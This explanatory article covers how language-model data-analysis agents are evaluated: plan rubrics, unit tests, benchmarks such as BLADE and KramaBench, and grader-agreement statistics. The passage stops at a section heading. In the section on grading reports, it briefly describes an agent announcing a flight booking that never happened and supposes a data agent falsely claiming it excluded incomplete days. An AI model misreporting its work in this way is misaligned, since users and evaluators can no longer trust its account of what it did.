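# Evaluating language-model agents that plan and run data analyses

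## What does an agent do when it plans and runs a data analysis?

A data-analysis agent is a program, built around a large language model, that takes a question and some data and works towards an answer by writing and running code. The model only produces text, so other software has to run the code it writes. If a manager asks which sales region is growing fastest, for example, the model can write a few lines of Python to compute the growth rates, and the other software runs them and returns the output. The agent reads the output, chooses the next step, and repeats the process until it has a result to report. Companies now ask these agents everyday business questions, and researchers have built dozens of benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) to measure how good their answers are.

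### The agent loop

The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model instructions and tools, keeps a record of earlier steps and decides when to retry. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The same model may therefore score better or worse in a different harness.

The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where a mistake cannot damage anything outside. If the code crashes, the harness passes the error message back to the model. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for fitness-watch data that works this way. After a crash, the model receives the original question, the plan and the error message, and it rewrites the code until it runs and yields a number.

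Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, a survey of such systems, write the whole process as a mapping:

A(T, D₀, E, M) → ((a₁, o₁, D₁), (a₂, o₂, D₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ, Dₙ), R)

T is the task in ordinary language, D₀ the data at the start, E the environment in which code runs, and M the model. At each step the agent takes an action a, such as running a query, receives an observation o, and leaves the data in a new state D. R is the finished product, which may be a table, a chart, a report or a trained model. The observation shows only part of the data. If an agent accidentally drops half the rows of a table and then prints the top five, those five rows look normal, and every later step uses the damaged table.

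Wrong results that look right are harder for an agent to catch than crashes, which produce an error message. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that checks its intermediate results for warning signs. If a query returns no rows, for example, the agent goes back to the filter or join that removed them. Xu and colleagues also list faults that are harder to notice because they leave a full and plausible table, such as joins that match many rows to many rows, or unhandled empty cells. They warn that these "can silently invalidate results".

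### The stages of an analysis

There is no standard list of stages in a data analysis. *Large Language Models in the Data Science Lifecycle* (2025), a literature review, describes five, from problem definition to deployment and maintenance, and notes that no lifecycle model is universally accepted. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025) uses six, beginning with business understanding. Both schemes also cover building predictive models. For an agent that answers a question from data, a simpler sequence is enough: understanding the request, finding the data, planning the analysis, writing and running code, interpreting the results, and reporting them.

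In an example from Heydari and colleagues, a person who wears a fitness watch asks, "Am I getting more fit recently?" The agent first has to work out what the question means, because no column in the data is named "fitness" and "recently" could mean two weeks or a year.

Finding the data is simple here. The agent has one table with a row per day (steps, sleep, resting heart rate), one with a row per recorded activity, and one with typical values for each age group and gender. It can be much harder elsewhere. OpenAI's data platform holds about 70,000 datasets, many of them near-duplicates, and Xu and colleagues say that finding the right table is one of the most time-consuming parts of an analysis.

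The agent first plans what to compute, then writes and runs code to produce the numbers. Next, it interprets the numbers to decide what conclusions they support. For example, it judges whether an extra thousand steps a day is more than ordinary variation, and whether more steps mean better fitness. It then reports the answer to the user, along with anything the user needs to know before relying on it. The agent may move back and forth between these stages. If it finds the heart-rate column mostly empty, it has to plan again.

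### The parts of a plan

An analysis plan is a statement, made before any computing, of how the data will answer the question. In the scheme of Heydari and colleagues, a plan has to settle:

- the concepts to measure, such as fitness or sleep quality;
- the columns that stand for those concepts;
- filters, which keep only the relevant rows, such as the last three months;
- joins, which combine tables, for instance by matching each workout to that day's sleep record;
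- aggregations, which turn many rows into a few figures, such as a monthly average;
- a check that there is enough data, counting both rows and filled cells; and
- the statistical method, which may be a simple average or a formal test of whether two periods differ by more than chance would explain.

They also set a standard of precision. Two analysts who follow the same plan on the same data should arrive at the same number.

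The fitness question has more than one good plan. The table shows two, one based on daily steps and the other on recorded runs. The thresholds for "enough data" follow examples in the instructions Heydari and colleagues gave their planner.

| Part of the plan | Steps plan | Running plan |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Everyday activity and heart health | Running performance |
| Columns | Daily steps, resting heart rate | Distance, duration and average heart rate of each run |
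| Filter | All days from 1 September to 30 November | All runs in the same three months |
| Join | None (a comparison with other people would need the population table) | None |
| Aggregation | Average for each month | Speed of each run, then the median for each month |
| Enough data? | No more than half the days missing in any month | At least five runs in each month |
| Method | Test whether daily steps differ between September and November | Test whether speed differs between September and November, at a similar heart rate |

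Each plan implies a different central step in the code. For the steps plan, in Python, it is roughly this:

```python
recent = summary_df.loc["2026-09-01":"2026-11-30"]
recent.groupby(recent.index.month)[["steps", "resting_heart_rate"]].mean()
```

For the running plan, the program has to pick out the runs and calculate a speed that the watch did not store:

```python
runs = activities_df[(activities_df["activity_name"] == "RUNNING")
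                     & (activities_df["start_time"] >= "2026-09-01")].copy()
runs["speed"] = runs["distance"] / (runs["duration"] / 60)
runs.groupby(runs["start_time"].dt.month)[["speed", "average_heart_rate"]].median()
```

The plans can give opposite answers even if neither is mistaken. Someone who has started walking to work but stopped training will look fitter if the analyst measures steps and less fit if the analyst measures running speed. The plans differ in their estimand, the exact quantity an analyst sets out to estimate. Human analysts with the same data and question also differ in this way.

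### One wrong choice

Other differences are plain mistakes. Suppose the user wore the watch every day in September and averaged 8,000 steps a day. In November the user wore it on only 20 of the 30 days and walked 180,000 steps on those days. If the watch recorded the other ten days as zeros, the code above divides 180,000 by 30 and gets 6,000, so the agent tells the user that activity has fallen by a quarter. Dividing by the 20 days the user wore the watch gives 9,000, a rise of one eighth.

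Both versions run without errors. The Python library in the example, pandas, skips empty cells when it computes an average, so the code would have been harmless if the watch had left the missing days blank. The average is wrong when missing days are recorded as zeros, or when an earlier "cleaning" line has filled the blanks with zeros. The check for enough data does not catch this error, because only a third of November is missing and the plan allows up to half.

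Even 9,000 may overstate the user's daily average for November, because it covers only the days on which the user wore the watch, and people may leave a watch at home on lazy days. The user walked more in November only if the ten unrecorded days averaged above 6,000 steps. A careful agent would report the average for the days of wear, mention the ten missing days, and perhaps check whether resting heart rate supports the same conclusion.

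A test of code alone misses all this, because someone else has already turned the question into a precise instruction, such as "return the average of the steps column for each month". Code that averages in the zeros follows that instruction exactly and passes. The fault lies in the instruction, which the agent would have had to write itself in real use. When Heydari and colleagues tested code separately, they deliberately started from plans that had already been rated highly. That is a fair way to isolate coding skill, but a high score does not show whether the agent would have thought of the missing days.

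### From code snippets to whole analyses

Early benchmarks tested only code, because that was what models could plausibly write. *DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,000 problems adapted from questions on StackOverflow, a help site for programmers. Each problem gave the model a description and a program with a gap to fill. The reference solutions average 3.6 lines. The benchmark ran the completed program on test inputs and compared the output with the right answer. For about a fifth of the problems, it also checked for required or forbidden commands, so that a slow loop could not pass where the user had wanted something efficient. OpenAI's Codex-002, the best model at the time, solved 43.3% of the problems, but that result is now out of date.

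Lai and colleagues also found that the model had memorised solutions to well-known exercises. It scored 72.5% on a sample from one popular set, but only 23.6% after they changed the required result without making the problems harder (a minimum instead of a maximum, for example). They altered more than half of their own problems for that reason.

Later code-only tests have longer and clearer problems. *DSCodeBench* (2025) criticises the older set for vague wording and very short solutions, and uses structured descriptions instead. However, the model still receives a specification and does not choose what to compute.

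The larger change came when benchmark designers began to give agents data files and a question. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025), a survey of these evaluation tools, describes several from 2024. InfiAgent-DABench has 257 questions about data files, each with a fixed answer, such as whether a country's wealth and life expectancy have a linear relationship. DA-Code has 500 tasks and requires several programming languages. BLADE and InsightBench make much looser requests and let the agent choose its own approach. In BLADE, the agent works from a scientific dataset and a real research question. By May 2026, the focus had shifted again, to analyses with many dependent steps, as in *LongDS-Bench* (2026).

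### What the benchmarks cover

Testini and colleagues sorted 34 evaluations by the kind of work each requires. Fifteen test assistants, where a person fixes the sequence of steps and the model fills them in, and 19 test agents, which choose their own steps. They list 16 activities in three groups: goal-oriented work such as preparing data and fitting models, exploratory work such as finding out which questions the data could answer, and data management such as acquiring data or designing a database.

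The coverage is uneven. Of the 19 agent evaluations, 16 involve understanding a supplied dataset. None of the 34 involves acquiring data or working out what product or service the results might support. Only three of the agent evaluations include a user the agent can talk to, and in all three the user is simulated.

The most telling gap is in what the survey calls business understanding, which means defining the problem and drafting a plan to solve it. This stage determines whether the analysis fits its purpose. Three of the agent evaluations require it, but none grades it directly. BLADE comes close by comparing an agent's choice of variables, transformations and model with several expert solutions, but it gives the agent the research question.

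Testini and colleagues give two reasons for the neglect. Exploratory work has no fixed right answer to score against, and tasks such as interpreting a client's needs or collecting data require realistic interactions with the outside world, which are expensive to set up. These reasons are practical and do not suggest that the neglected activities matter less. Because the benchmarks mostly leave these activities out, a high average across them is mostly evidence about the middle of an analysis. The survey's newest entries date from the first half of 2025, so its counts describe the field at that time.

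### Four things to grade

An evaluator can grade the plan, the code, the final answer or the report. The choice decides which mistakes will show up.

Grading the plan means reading it before the analysis runs, usually against a rubric (a list of criteria with points). For the fitness question, a rubric could give points for setting a time period, using columns that exist, and dealing with days when the user did not wear the watch. A grader using this rubric would catch the problem with the zeros, but not mistakes the agent later made in coding a sound plan.

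An evaluator can grade the code by running it on inputs with known outputs. For example, the evaluator might supply a month of data with ten days missing and check that the program returns 9,000 and not 6,000. Such tests are easy to repeat and scoring them takes little judgement, but someone must first decide what the program should do.

Grading the final answer means comparing it with a key, which gives an end-to-end score if the agent has done every stage itself. Xu and colleagues do something similar. They keep a set of questions with handwritten reference queries, run the agent's query and the reference query, and compare both the queries and their results. A key works well when a company has one agreed definition of a measure such as weekly active users. For the fitness question, a key based on steps would mark a careful analysis based on running as wrong. An answer can also be right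 by luck. If the user averaged 3,000 steps on the ten unrecorded days, activity did fall in November, to 7,000 steps a day, and the agent that counted those days as zero would score a point for reporting the fall.

Grading the report means checking whether the conclusion follows from the numbers and whether the agent mentions that a third of November is missing. A person can do this, or a second language model, called an LLM judge. But the report alone is not enough evidence. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that announces a flight booking when the database contains no reservation. Similarly, a data agent could write that it had excluded incomplete days when its code did not, and a grader would have to read the code to find out.

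## How can the plan and the code be graded separately?

An agent that reports a wrong number may have planned the wrong calculation, or planned the right one and coded it badly. The final answer alone does not show which. An evaluator can find out by grading the plan before any code exists, then giving the agent a plan that experts consider good and grading only the code. Heydari and colleagues did both in August 2025 with the fitness-watch agent from the previous section. That agent is one part of a larger Google research system, the Personal Health Agent. They published their rubric, prompts and sample tests, so readers can see what earned each score.

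The agent already plans and codes in separate stages, each with its own prompt. The baseline in both tests was Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, with much shorter prompts. The agent used models of the same generation.

### A rubric for plans

With four data-science experts, Heydari and colleagues wrote a rubric that covers six dimensions of a plan:

- timeframe: the plan sets a sensible and exact period where one would help;
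- data transforms: the columns exist, and any reshaping of the data is logical and clear enough for someone else to repeat;
- data sufficiency: the plan includes a check for enough rows and enough filled cells;
- summary statistics: averages, medians and similar figures suit the question;
- statistical tests: the choice of test is reasonable, and its assumptions fit the data;
- overall alignment: the user would get a satisfactory answer.

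These dimensions break down into 26 questions, many of them conditional. For example, if the plan contains a statistical test, the grader judges whether the test is reasonable; if not, the grader decides whether the plan needed one. The plan loses points for unfavourable answers. Heydari and colleagues give the maximum deduction as 16 points, but the category totals in their results add up to 18, and they calculate percentages out of 18.

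The rubric originally had 33 questions, but the team dropped seven because experts disagreed on them or they rarely applied. Four of these were about whether the planner had any basis for fixed numbers in the plan, such as a cut-off of 10,000 steps. The other three were about whether a summary statistic suited the distribution of the data. The shorter rubric gives more consistent scores, but a plan no longer loses a point for using an arbitrary cut-off.

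### One plan scored by hand

Suppose an agent proposes this plan for the question "Am I getting more fit recently?":

1. Use the daily table for the last three months.
2. Calculate average daily steps and average resting heart rate for the first month and the third.
3. Continue only if each of those months has at least 15 rows and at least half of its heart-rate cells contain a value.
4. Compare daily steps in the two months, using a t-test if the steps look roughly normal and a rank-based test if they do not.

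A t-test is a standard test for a difference between two averages. A rank-based test uses only the order of the values, so it works better on lopsided data. The score below deducts one point for each unfavourable answer and uses the category totals from Heydari and colleagues. Their results combine summary statistics and statistical tests in one category.

| Category | Judgement | Points |
|---|---|---|
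| Timeframe | The period is sensible, but "last three months" could mean calendar months or the last 90 days | 1 of 2 |
| Data transforms | The columns exist and, going by the table's description, the data need no reshaping | 4 of 4 |
| Data sufficiency | The plan checks rows and cells, but it leaves out the cells of the steps column | 4 of 5 |
| Statistics and tests | The averages and tests are suitable, but two analysts could disagree about "roughly normal" | 5 of 6 |
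| Overall alignment | The user gets a usable answer | 1 of 1 |
| Total | | 15 of 18 (83%) |

The plan scored 83% but leads to a wrong answer for the user from the previous section, whose watch recorded zero steps on ten unworn days in November. November has 30 rows and, if heart rate is blank on the unworn days, 20 filled heart-rate cells, so both checks pass. The code then includes the zeros in the average, and the agent tells the user that activity has fallen.

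A grader who knew about the zeros would have said that the plan needed a cleaning step and taken off at least one more point. But the LLM judge in this study receives only the question, the description of the tables and the plan, so it cannot detect a problem in the recorded values.

### How closely the graders agreed

Ten data scientists, all with doctorates in computer science, used the rubric to grade 141 plans that several language models had written for 100 questions. Between two and four experts graded each plan. They produced 354 annotations in 47 hours, or about eight minutes each. Two experts gave the same answer to a rubric question 80.2% of the time.

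Some of that agreement is luck. Two people who answered yes or no by tossing coins would agree half the time. Bennett's S, the statistic that Heydari and colleagues report, corrects for this:

S = (Q × P − 1) / (Q − 1)

P is the proportion of answers on which the graders agree, and Q is the number of possible answers. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. With two possible answers, the formula reduces to 2P − 1. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians label 20 recordings of a baby's heart rate as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, so P is 0.85 and the corrected figure is 0.70. For the plan rubric, 80.2% agreement gives about 0.60. Heydari and colleagues report 0.622, which they call moderate agreement. The difference is probably due to how they averaged over questions and graders.

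Bennett's S can be too high when nearly every plan deserves the same answer. If two careless graders each mark nine plans in ten "no" at random and the rest "yes", they will agree on 82% of plans (0.9² + 0.1²). That gives an S of 0.64, even though their marks contain no information about which plans are good. Cohen's kappa, another measure that Vanbelle and colleagues describe, takes account of how often each grader says yes or no, and it is 0 in this case.

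Agreement also varied widely between questions. Experts agreed 95% of the time on whether a plan included a statistical test, but when a plan had no test, they agreed only 57% of the time on whether it needed one. They agreed 59% of the time on whether a timeframe would improve the answer. The last two questions are about what a planner should have thought of, which is a large part of what makes a plan good. Agreement on overall alignment was 74%.

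Paying experts to grade every new plan would be expensive, so the team built an LLM judge, also on Gemini 2.0 Flash. They developed it on 75 of the questions and tested it on the other 25. There, the judge agreed with individual experts 82.4% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another (82.2%). That is reassuring, although a judge may miss the same errors as a planner built on the same family of models.

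The team also compared the total points that the judge and the experts took off each plan, using the intraclass correlation. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, define it in general terms as:

ICC = variance of interest / (variance of interest + unwanted variance)

Here the variance of interest comes from real differences in quality between plans, and the unwanted variance comes from inconsistency between graders. The judge's value was 0.838, so roughly 84% of the variation in scores reflected the plans and 16% reflected noise. Liljequist and colleagues note that researchers often treat values above 0.8 or 0.9 as good or excellent, but that what is good enough should depend on the intended use.

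Heydari and colleagues used a version of the intraclass correlation, ICC(3,1), that ignores any constant difference between graders. If experts give three plans 10, 12 and 15 points and the judge gives them 8, 10 and 13, the correlation is still 1. A uniformly harsh judge has little effect on a comparison between two agents, because both lose the same amount, but it lowers each agent's score. When such differences are present, Liljequist and colleagues recommend also reporting a version that penalises them.

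The correlation also depends on how varied the plans are. If the variance between plans is 4 and the noise variance is 1, the correlation is 0.8. If the variance between plans is only 1 and the noise is the same, the correlation falls to 0.5. A judge that can separate good plans from terrible ones may therefore do much worse when all the plans are fairly good.

### What the plan test found

The judge then graded plans from the agent and the base model for 99 questions.

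| Category (maximum points) | Base model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Timeframe (2) | 70.7% | 96.0% |
| Data transforms (4) | 59.8% | 68.2% |
| Data sufficiency (5) | 5.3% | 66.5% |
| Statistics and tests (6) | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| Overall alignment (1) | 71.7% | 85.9% |
| Total (18) | 53.7% | 75.6% |

The agent did significantly better than the base model in every category except statistics and tests, where the small difference is consistent with chance (p = 0.63). Heydari and colleagues conclude that the base model was already good at choosing standard statistical methods. However, the base model's plans almost never included a check that there was enough data.

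Data sufficiency accounts for 3.06 of the 3.95 points by which the agent outscored the base model on average. Without that category, the agent would score about 79% and the base model about 72%.

The prompts explain much of this. The baseline prompt tells the model that it is an expert data scientist, asks for a step-by-step approach and supplies the user's question, but does not describe the tables. The agent's prompt lists every table and column, and requires exact dates. It also tells the model to set a minimum amount of data, check important columns for missing values and specify what should happen if a check fails. These instructions closely follow the rubric's headings, so the agent was working from something like the marking scheme.

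The jump from 5.3% to 66.5% is therefore weak evidence of what the base model could do, but better evidence of what it does when nobody asks for a check. People asking about their fitness are unlikely to ask for one. Even with explicit instructions, the agent lost a third of the points for data sufficiency. A baseline with the same table descriptions but no list of required checks would have made it easier to see where the improvement came from.

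### Turning a plan into unit tests

For the code test, seven data scientists took 25 questions with highly rated plans and turned each plan into a precise programming task. Each task had a function header, which names the inputs, and a description of what the function must calculate and return. The data scientists then wrote their own solution and a set of unit tests, which are short programs that run a function on made-up data and compare the result with the expected one. They wrote 173 tests in 75 hours, or about three hours per plan.

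One of the 25 questions is about how active a user is after sleeping less than four hours. The analysis compares activity after short nights with activity after other nights, and it requires at least 30 days in each group. One test supplies only five days of data. In shortened form, it looks like this:

```python
def test_too_little_data():
    summary_df = pd.DataFrame(
        {"sleep_minutes": [400, 300, 200, 450, 350],
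         "steps": [8000, 7000, 6000, 9000, 8500]},
        index=pd.date_range("2023-01-01", periods=5))
    empty = pd.DataFrame()
    result = analysis(summary_df, empty, empty, empty)
    assert result == ("Insufficient data for analysis. "
                      "Less than 30 days in one or both groups.")
```

Four hours is 240 minutes, so only the night of 200 minutes counts as short. A function that didn't check group sizes would compare that single day with the other four and report a difference. To pass, the function has to count the days in each group, stop, and return the expected message. The message must match exactly, so the written description has to specify the wording. Otherwise, a function that stopped for the right reason could fail because it worded the message differently.

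The test checks for only one mistake. A function that matched each day's steps to the wrong night would still pass, because it would stop before the mismatch mattered. Other tests in the same set supply more data. One contains 1,000 days of heavily skewed values and requires the function to choose the rank-based Mann–Whitney U test. Another contains normally distributed values and requires a t-test.

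### What the code test found

On the first attempt, the agent passed 75.5% of the tests and the base model passed 58.4%. The agent failed 42 tests and the base model failed 72. Data-handling errors account for 25 of those 30 fewer failures, occurring in 25.4% of tests with the base model and 11.0% with the agent. In the tests without data-handling errors, the agent also had lower rates of general programming, logic and output errors, but those differences were too small to rule out chance.

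Here too, the agent had more help than the baseline. Its prompt includes a warning that dates are the tables' row labels rather than an ordinary column, a common source of broken pandas code. The baseline prompt contains only the table descriptions and the task. The warning may explain part of the drop in data-handling errors, although Heydari and colleagues did not test it on its own.

Allowing the agent up to five attempts raised its pass rate only to 79.0%. The small gain makes sense because only a crash triggers a retry, and a function can return a wrong value without crashing.

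The pass rate is also a share of tests, not of whole programs. Each of the 25 programs faced an average of about seven tests. The agent's 42 failures could have been concentrated in a few programs, leaving around 19 entirely correct, or spread so evenly that every program contained at least one fault. That difference matters more to someone who wants to rely on the code than a few points on the pass rate.

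Newer models have overtaken the Gemini 2.0 generation, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The design is likely to stay useful longer, because anyone can run the same kind of unit tests on a newer model and the results do not depend on a judge.

### Why the two scores cannot be multiplied

Multiplying the plan score by the code score (0.756 × 0.755) does not show that the agent gets about 57% of analyses right.

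A study of programming tasks, *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), sets out the relationship between the two stages in general form:

p ~ M_P(p | x)  and  c ~ M_C(c | x, p)

Here x is the problem, p the plan and c the code. M_P is the model that plans and M_C the model that codes, and they may be the same model. The vertical bar means "given". The code depends on the plan that the coder receives, so the chance that both stages are right is:

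P(plan right) × P(code right, given that the plan is right)

Neither test measures the first term. The plan score of 75.6% is an average share of rubric points, and the plan scored by hand above shows that a plan can earn 83% of the points and still lead to a wrong answer. Plans can also lose points for vague wording that doesn't prevent a right answer.

The code score is closer to the second term, but it is measured on plans that experts had rated highly and then made more precise. In ordinary use, the coding stage receives the plan as the planning stage wrote it, so the model has to interpret phrases such as "the last three months" and "roughly normal". The agent could well perform worse on its own plans.

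Even if both scores were true probabilities, multiplying them would assume that failures at the two stages are unrelated. A question that is hard to plan for may also be hard to code. The agent could get as many as 75.5% of analyses right if the failures at both stages fell on the same questions, or as few as 51% if they fell on different ones. The only way to find the actual figure is to run the agent from question to answer and grade the result.

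Reasoning and code can be graded separately even when the agent runs the whole analysis itself. *Transforming Wearable Data into Personal Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents* (2024), an earlier study of fitness-watch data, had annotators grade the reasoning and the code behind the same final answers, with a separate rubric for each. For the code, they considered whether it used the right columns and the right period. For example, if a user wanted an average for the last 30 days and the code averaged the entire record, it failed on the period. With this design, the agent's earlier mistakes can still affect its later steps. However, someone has to read the code, which is slower and less repeatable than running unit tests. KramaBench, a benchmark of data pipelines, also has a separate score for pipeline design.

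### Comparing an agent's choices with those of experts

Heydari and colleagues' rubric describes what a sound plan should contain, but it does not list the particular choices that experts would make. *BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024), the scientific benchmark from the previous section, does list them. It contains 12 datasets, each with a research question from published work, such as whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Ken Gu also worked on the later Personal Health Agent study, and the two benchmarks divide an analysis into similar parts.

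To build the answer key, 11 analysts with an average of six years' experience worked on the questions independently and recorded every decision. They then reviewed one another's choices, along with suggestions from GPT-4. Agreement on the analysts' own suggestions was 80% for variables and 75% for data transformations. For GPT-4's suggestions, it was 13% and 27%, and many of those were left out of the key. After the analysts met to settle disagreements, the key contained 536 decisions, including many alternatives for the same step.

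The decisions are of three kinds. Conceptual variables are the ideas an analyst wants to measure and their roles as cause, outcome or control. A control is a factor the analyst holds constant to make the comparison fair. Transformations turn the raw columns into measures of those ideas. For example, an analyst who thinks a player's build affects referees could calculate body mass index from height and weight. Modelling decisions are the choice of statistical model and the variables that go into it. For the red-card question alone, the key has 16 conceptual variables, 77 transformations and 41 modelling decisions.

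An agent submits a list of variables, a function that transforms the data and a function that fits the model. BLADE matches each part with the answer key using its own method for that part.

A language model (GPT-4o) checks whether two descriptions of conceptual variables mean the same thing. For example, "player physicality" matches "how physically imposing the player is" if both have the same role in the analysis.

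For transformations, GPT-4o breaks the agent's code into individual steps, such as filtering or grouping. The benchmark software arranges these in a graph that shows which columns each step uses and changes. It then looks for matches in two ways:

- Value matching compares the contents of the columns. If a column in the agent's table has the same values as one in an expert's table, the agent gets credit for that column and for all the steps that led to it. The order of the steps does not matter if the result is the same.
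- Graph matching compares the kind of step and the columns involved, and ignores exact numbers. An agent that keeps rows with a value above 0.45 matches an expert who used 0.5.

In the fitness example, value matching would distinguish an analyst who removed the days with zero steps from one who included them in the average. Graph matching would treat "remove days with zero steps" and "remove days with fewer than 100 steps" as the same kind of decision.

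For statistical models, GPT-4o translates the agent's code into a short description, such as "linear regression", and compares it with the experts' descriptions. The benchmark also checks whether the statistical model includes the right conceptual variables, but it does not examine finer settings. Two of the researchers checked 615 of GPT-4o's outputs across all these tasks and found 92% to 97% correct, depending on the task.

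BLADE scores the matches by precision and coverage. For a set of decisions R from one run and an answer key G, the formulas are:

precision = |R ∩ G| / |R|

coverage@10 = |(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ R₁₀) ∩ G| / |G|

Precision is the share of an agent's decisions that appear in the key. Coverage@10 is the share of the key that the agent finds in ten separate runs. For statistical models, where each run submits only one, the coverage formula divides by ten if the key holds more than ten. The headline score, F1, combines the two measures:

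F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

Suppose the key has 20 decisions, and an agent submits four decisions in each of ten runs, two of which are in the key. Precision is 50%. If all ten runs find the same two decisions in the key, coverage is 10% and F1 is 17%. If together they find eight different decisions in the key, coverage is 40% and F1 is 44%. An agent that repeats a sound but basic analysis will therefore score badly.

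### What BLADE found in 2024

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best F1 score without access to a coding environment, at 43.9%. Gu and colleagues also tested five models as agents that could explore the data in a notebook for up to ten steps. GPT-4o did best, at 44.8%, up from 41.7% without the notebook. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved from 30.5% to 37.2%, but the other three models' scores changed by a point or less. Coverage rose for all of them, so precision probably fell for some.

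The stronger models had far more difficulty choosing what to do than writing code that ran. GPT-4o produced a working transformation function 96% of the time. But for building a statistical model with the right variables, every system had precision below 35% and coverage below 13%. For transformations, precision was below 60% and coverage below 27%.

Gu and colleagues read a sample of 56 outputs to see what was going wrong. GPT-3.5 often used one explanatory variable and no controls. GPT-4 tended to include more controls but sometimes added redundant ones, or used a single column where an analyst would have combined two into a more informative measure. Many submissions from GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro made no transformations. These analyses run, and some are defensible, but they are less thorough than the experts' analyses.

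The models did better when they only had to recognise a good choice. BLADE also has 188 multiple-choice questions about which variable or transformation is most or least justifiable, and the best general-purpose models did well on them. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, rightly treats recognising a good choice as a separate skill from carrying out an analysis. An agent that can pick the best of several options may not think of that option without being shown it.

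BLADE separates choices from code less cleanly than the Personal Health Agent tests do. If an agent's code crashes, the run scores zero, even if the choices behind it were good. This hardly affects GPT-4o, but the open-weight model Mixtral-8x22B produced working code only 73% of the time, so its score partly reflects coding failures. A defensible choice that none of the experts considered also counts against an agent. BLADE doesn't test interpretation either, so an agent could match every expert decision and still draw the wrong conclusion from the results.

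The emphasis on coverage is also debatable. Heydari and colleagues wanted their agent to give a user one appropriate analysis, which makes precision much more important than coverage. Coverage helps a researcher who wants to know whether a finding would hold under other reasonable choices. Combining precision and coverage in one number makes it hard to tell which kind of user an agent would serve well.

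The BLADE scores above come from 2024 models and shouldn't be used to judge current ones. *CausalVerify* (2026), a newer benchmark for questions of cause and effect, reports its measures separately instead of combining them into one score. For 259 cases based on real papers, it compares the model's choice of method and the direction of the effect with reference labels. On synthetic data, it records separately whether the model's code runs and whether the estimate is close enough to the correct one, so code that runs but gives a wrong estimate passes only the first measure.

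## How is a whole analysis scored when there is one right answer?

A benchmark can score a whole analysis without a human reader if every question has one right answer. A program compares each answer with a key and averages the points. Most of the work goes into writing the questions, because each one must lead competent analysts to the same answer.

### Making an analysis checkable

Benchmark designers decide in advance on the data, the question, the form of the answer, and the rule for comparing it with the answer key. The data is the easy part to fix, since designers can give every agent the same files. The key then stays valid even if the real-world figures change.

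"Am I getting more fit recently?", the question from the first section, has no answer key. A designer could narrow it to "What was the average number of steps per day in November 2026, leaving out days with zero steps? Round to the nearest whole number." For the user in that example, the only right answer is 9,000. But the new wording reveals part of the plan, which is to leave out the zeros. A designer who still wants to test planning has to leave some of the necessary information in the files for the agent to find.

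The answer also needs a fixed form, or a program will mark "nine thousand" wrong when the key contains 9000. Adyen's *DABStep Leaderboard* describes a benchmark that the payments company built with Hugging Face. Each answer must be a few words, a number, or a list separated by commas. The grading program ignores small differences in form and then looks for a nearly exact match. Agents may submit their reasoning too, but it does not affect the score.

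Numerical answers often also need a tolerance. *AgenticDataBench* (2026), which compares whole tables, lets numbers differ from the answer key by up to a set threshold but requires other columns to match exactly. A tolerance should allow harmless rounding but still catch real mistakes. For the 9,000 steps, a tolerance of 1% accepts anything from 8,910 to 9,090 and rejects 6,000. It would also accept the answer of an agent that had lost one ordinary day of data.

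### One task from prompt to score

*KramaBench* (Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of scoring to collections of real files. (Eugenie Lai is not the Lai of DS-1000.) The benchmark has 104 tasks and 1,764 files in six domains: archaeology, astronomy, biomedicine, environment, law and wildfires. Each domain has its own data lake, a store of files in mixed formats that nobody has organised for the question at hand.

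The team turned findings from published studies into questions. A second person then tried to solve each task independently, and a third compared the two solutions and removed ambiguities from the wording.

One archaeology task asks for the average potassium level, in parts per million, "from the first and last time the study recorded people" in the Maltese area. The agent should assume that potassium changes in a straight line between samples, and round to four decimal places. It gets the question and a folder of five files, but nobody tells it which files to use. The reference solution has seven steps:

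1. Load the two relevant files, a table of radiocarbon dates and a table of climate measurements.
2. Remove empty or irrelevant rows and columns.
3. Convert the radiocarbon dates, which count back from 1950, to calendar years.
4. Convert the ages in the climate table, which are in thousands of years, to calendar years.
5. Find the earliest and latest years with evidence of people.
6. Estimate the potassium level for every year in that span.
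7. Average those estimates.

For step 6, the estimate for a year t between two samples is:

K(t) = K₀ + (K₁ − K₀) × (t − t₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

K₀ and K₁ are the potassium levels in the samples, and t₀ and t₁ are their years. If one sample has 2.0 parts per million and the next has 2.4, the estimate for the year halfway between them is 2.2.

The question is still ambiguous after three people worked on it. An analyst could read "from the first and last time" as meaning only those two years and average two numbers instead of thousands. The sub-tasks that Lai and colleagues print for it also use two different spans, −7580 to −4050 in one and −4462 to −4055 in another.

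What a wrong reading costs depends on the matching rule. Suppose the key is 2.0000 and an agent that averages only the two end years gets 2.2000. If the task requires an exact number, the agent scores 0. If the task allows an approximate number, the score is:

score = 1 / (1 + |answer − key| / |key|)

The agent answered a different question but still scores 0.91, because its relative error is 0.1. An answer of zero would score 0.5. KramaBench has other rules for text and lists, as the made-up examples below show.

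| Type of answer | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number or text | 1 for a match, otherwise 0 | 41 instead of 42 scores 0 |
| Approximate number | Formula above | 2.2 instead of 2.0 scores 0.91 |
| Approximate text | An LLM judge decides whether the meaning is the same | "May 2016" for "the fifth month of 2016" should score 1 |
| List | F1, which combines precision and coverage | Three of four correct names plus two wrong ones score 0.67 |

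*OGDA* (2026), a later study that uses KramaBench, reports that only ten of the benchmark's 104 tasks need an LLM judge. The rest are scored mechanically. Because the scoring gives partial credit, a KramaBench score of 0.72 does not mean that the agent got 72% of the tasks right.

### What KramaBench's three levels show

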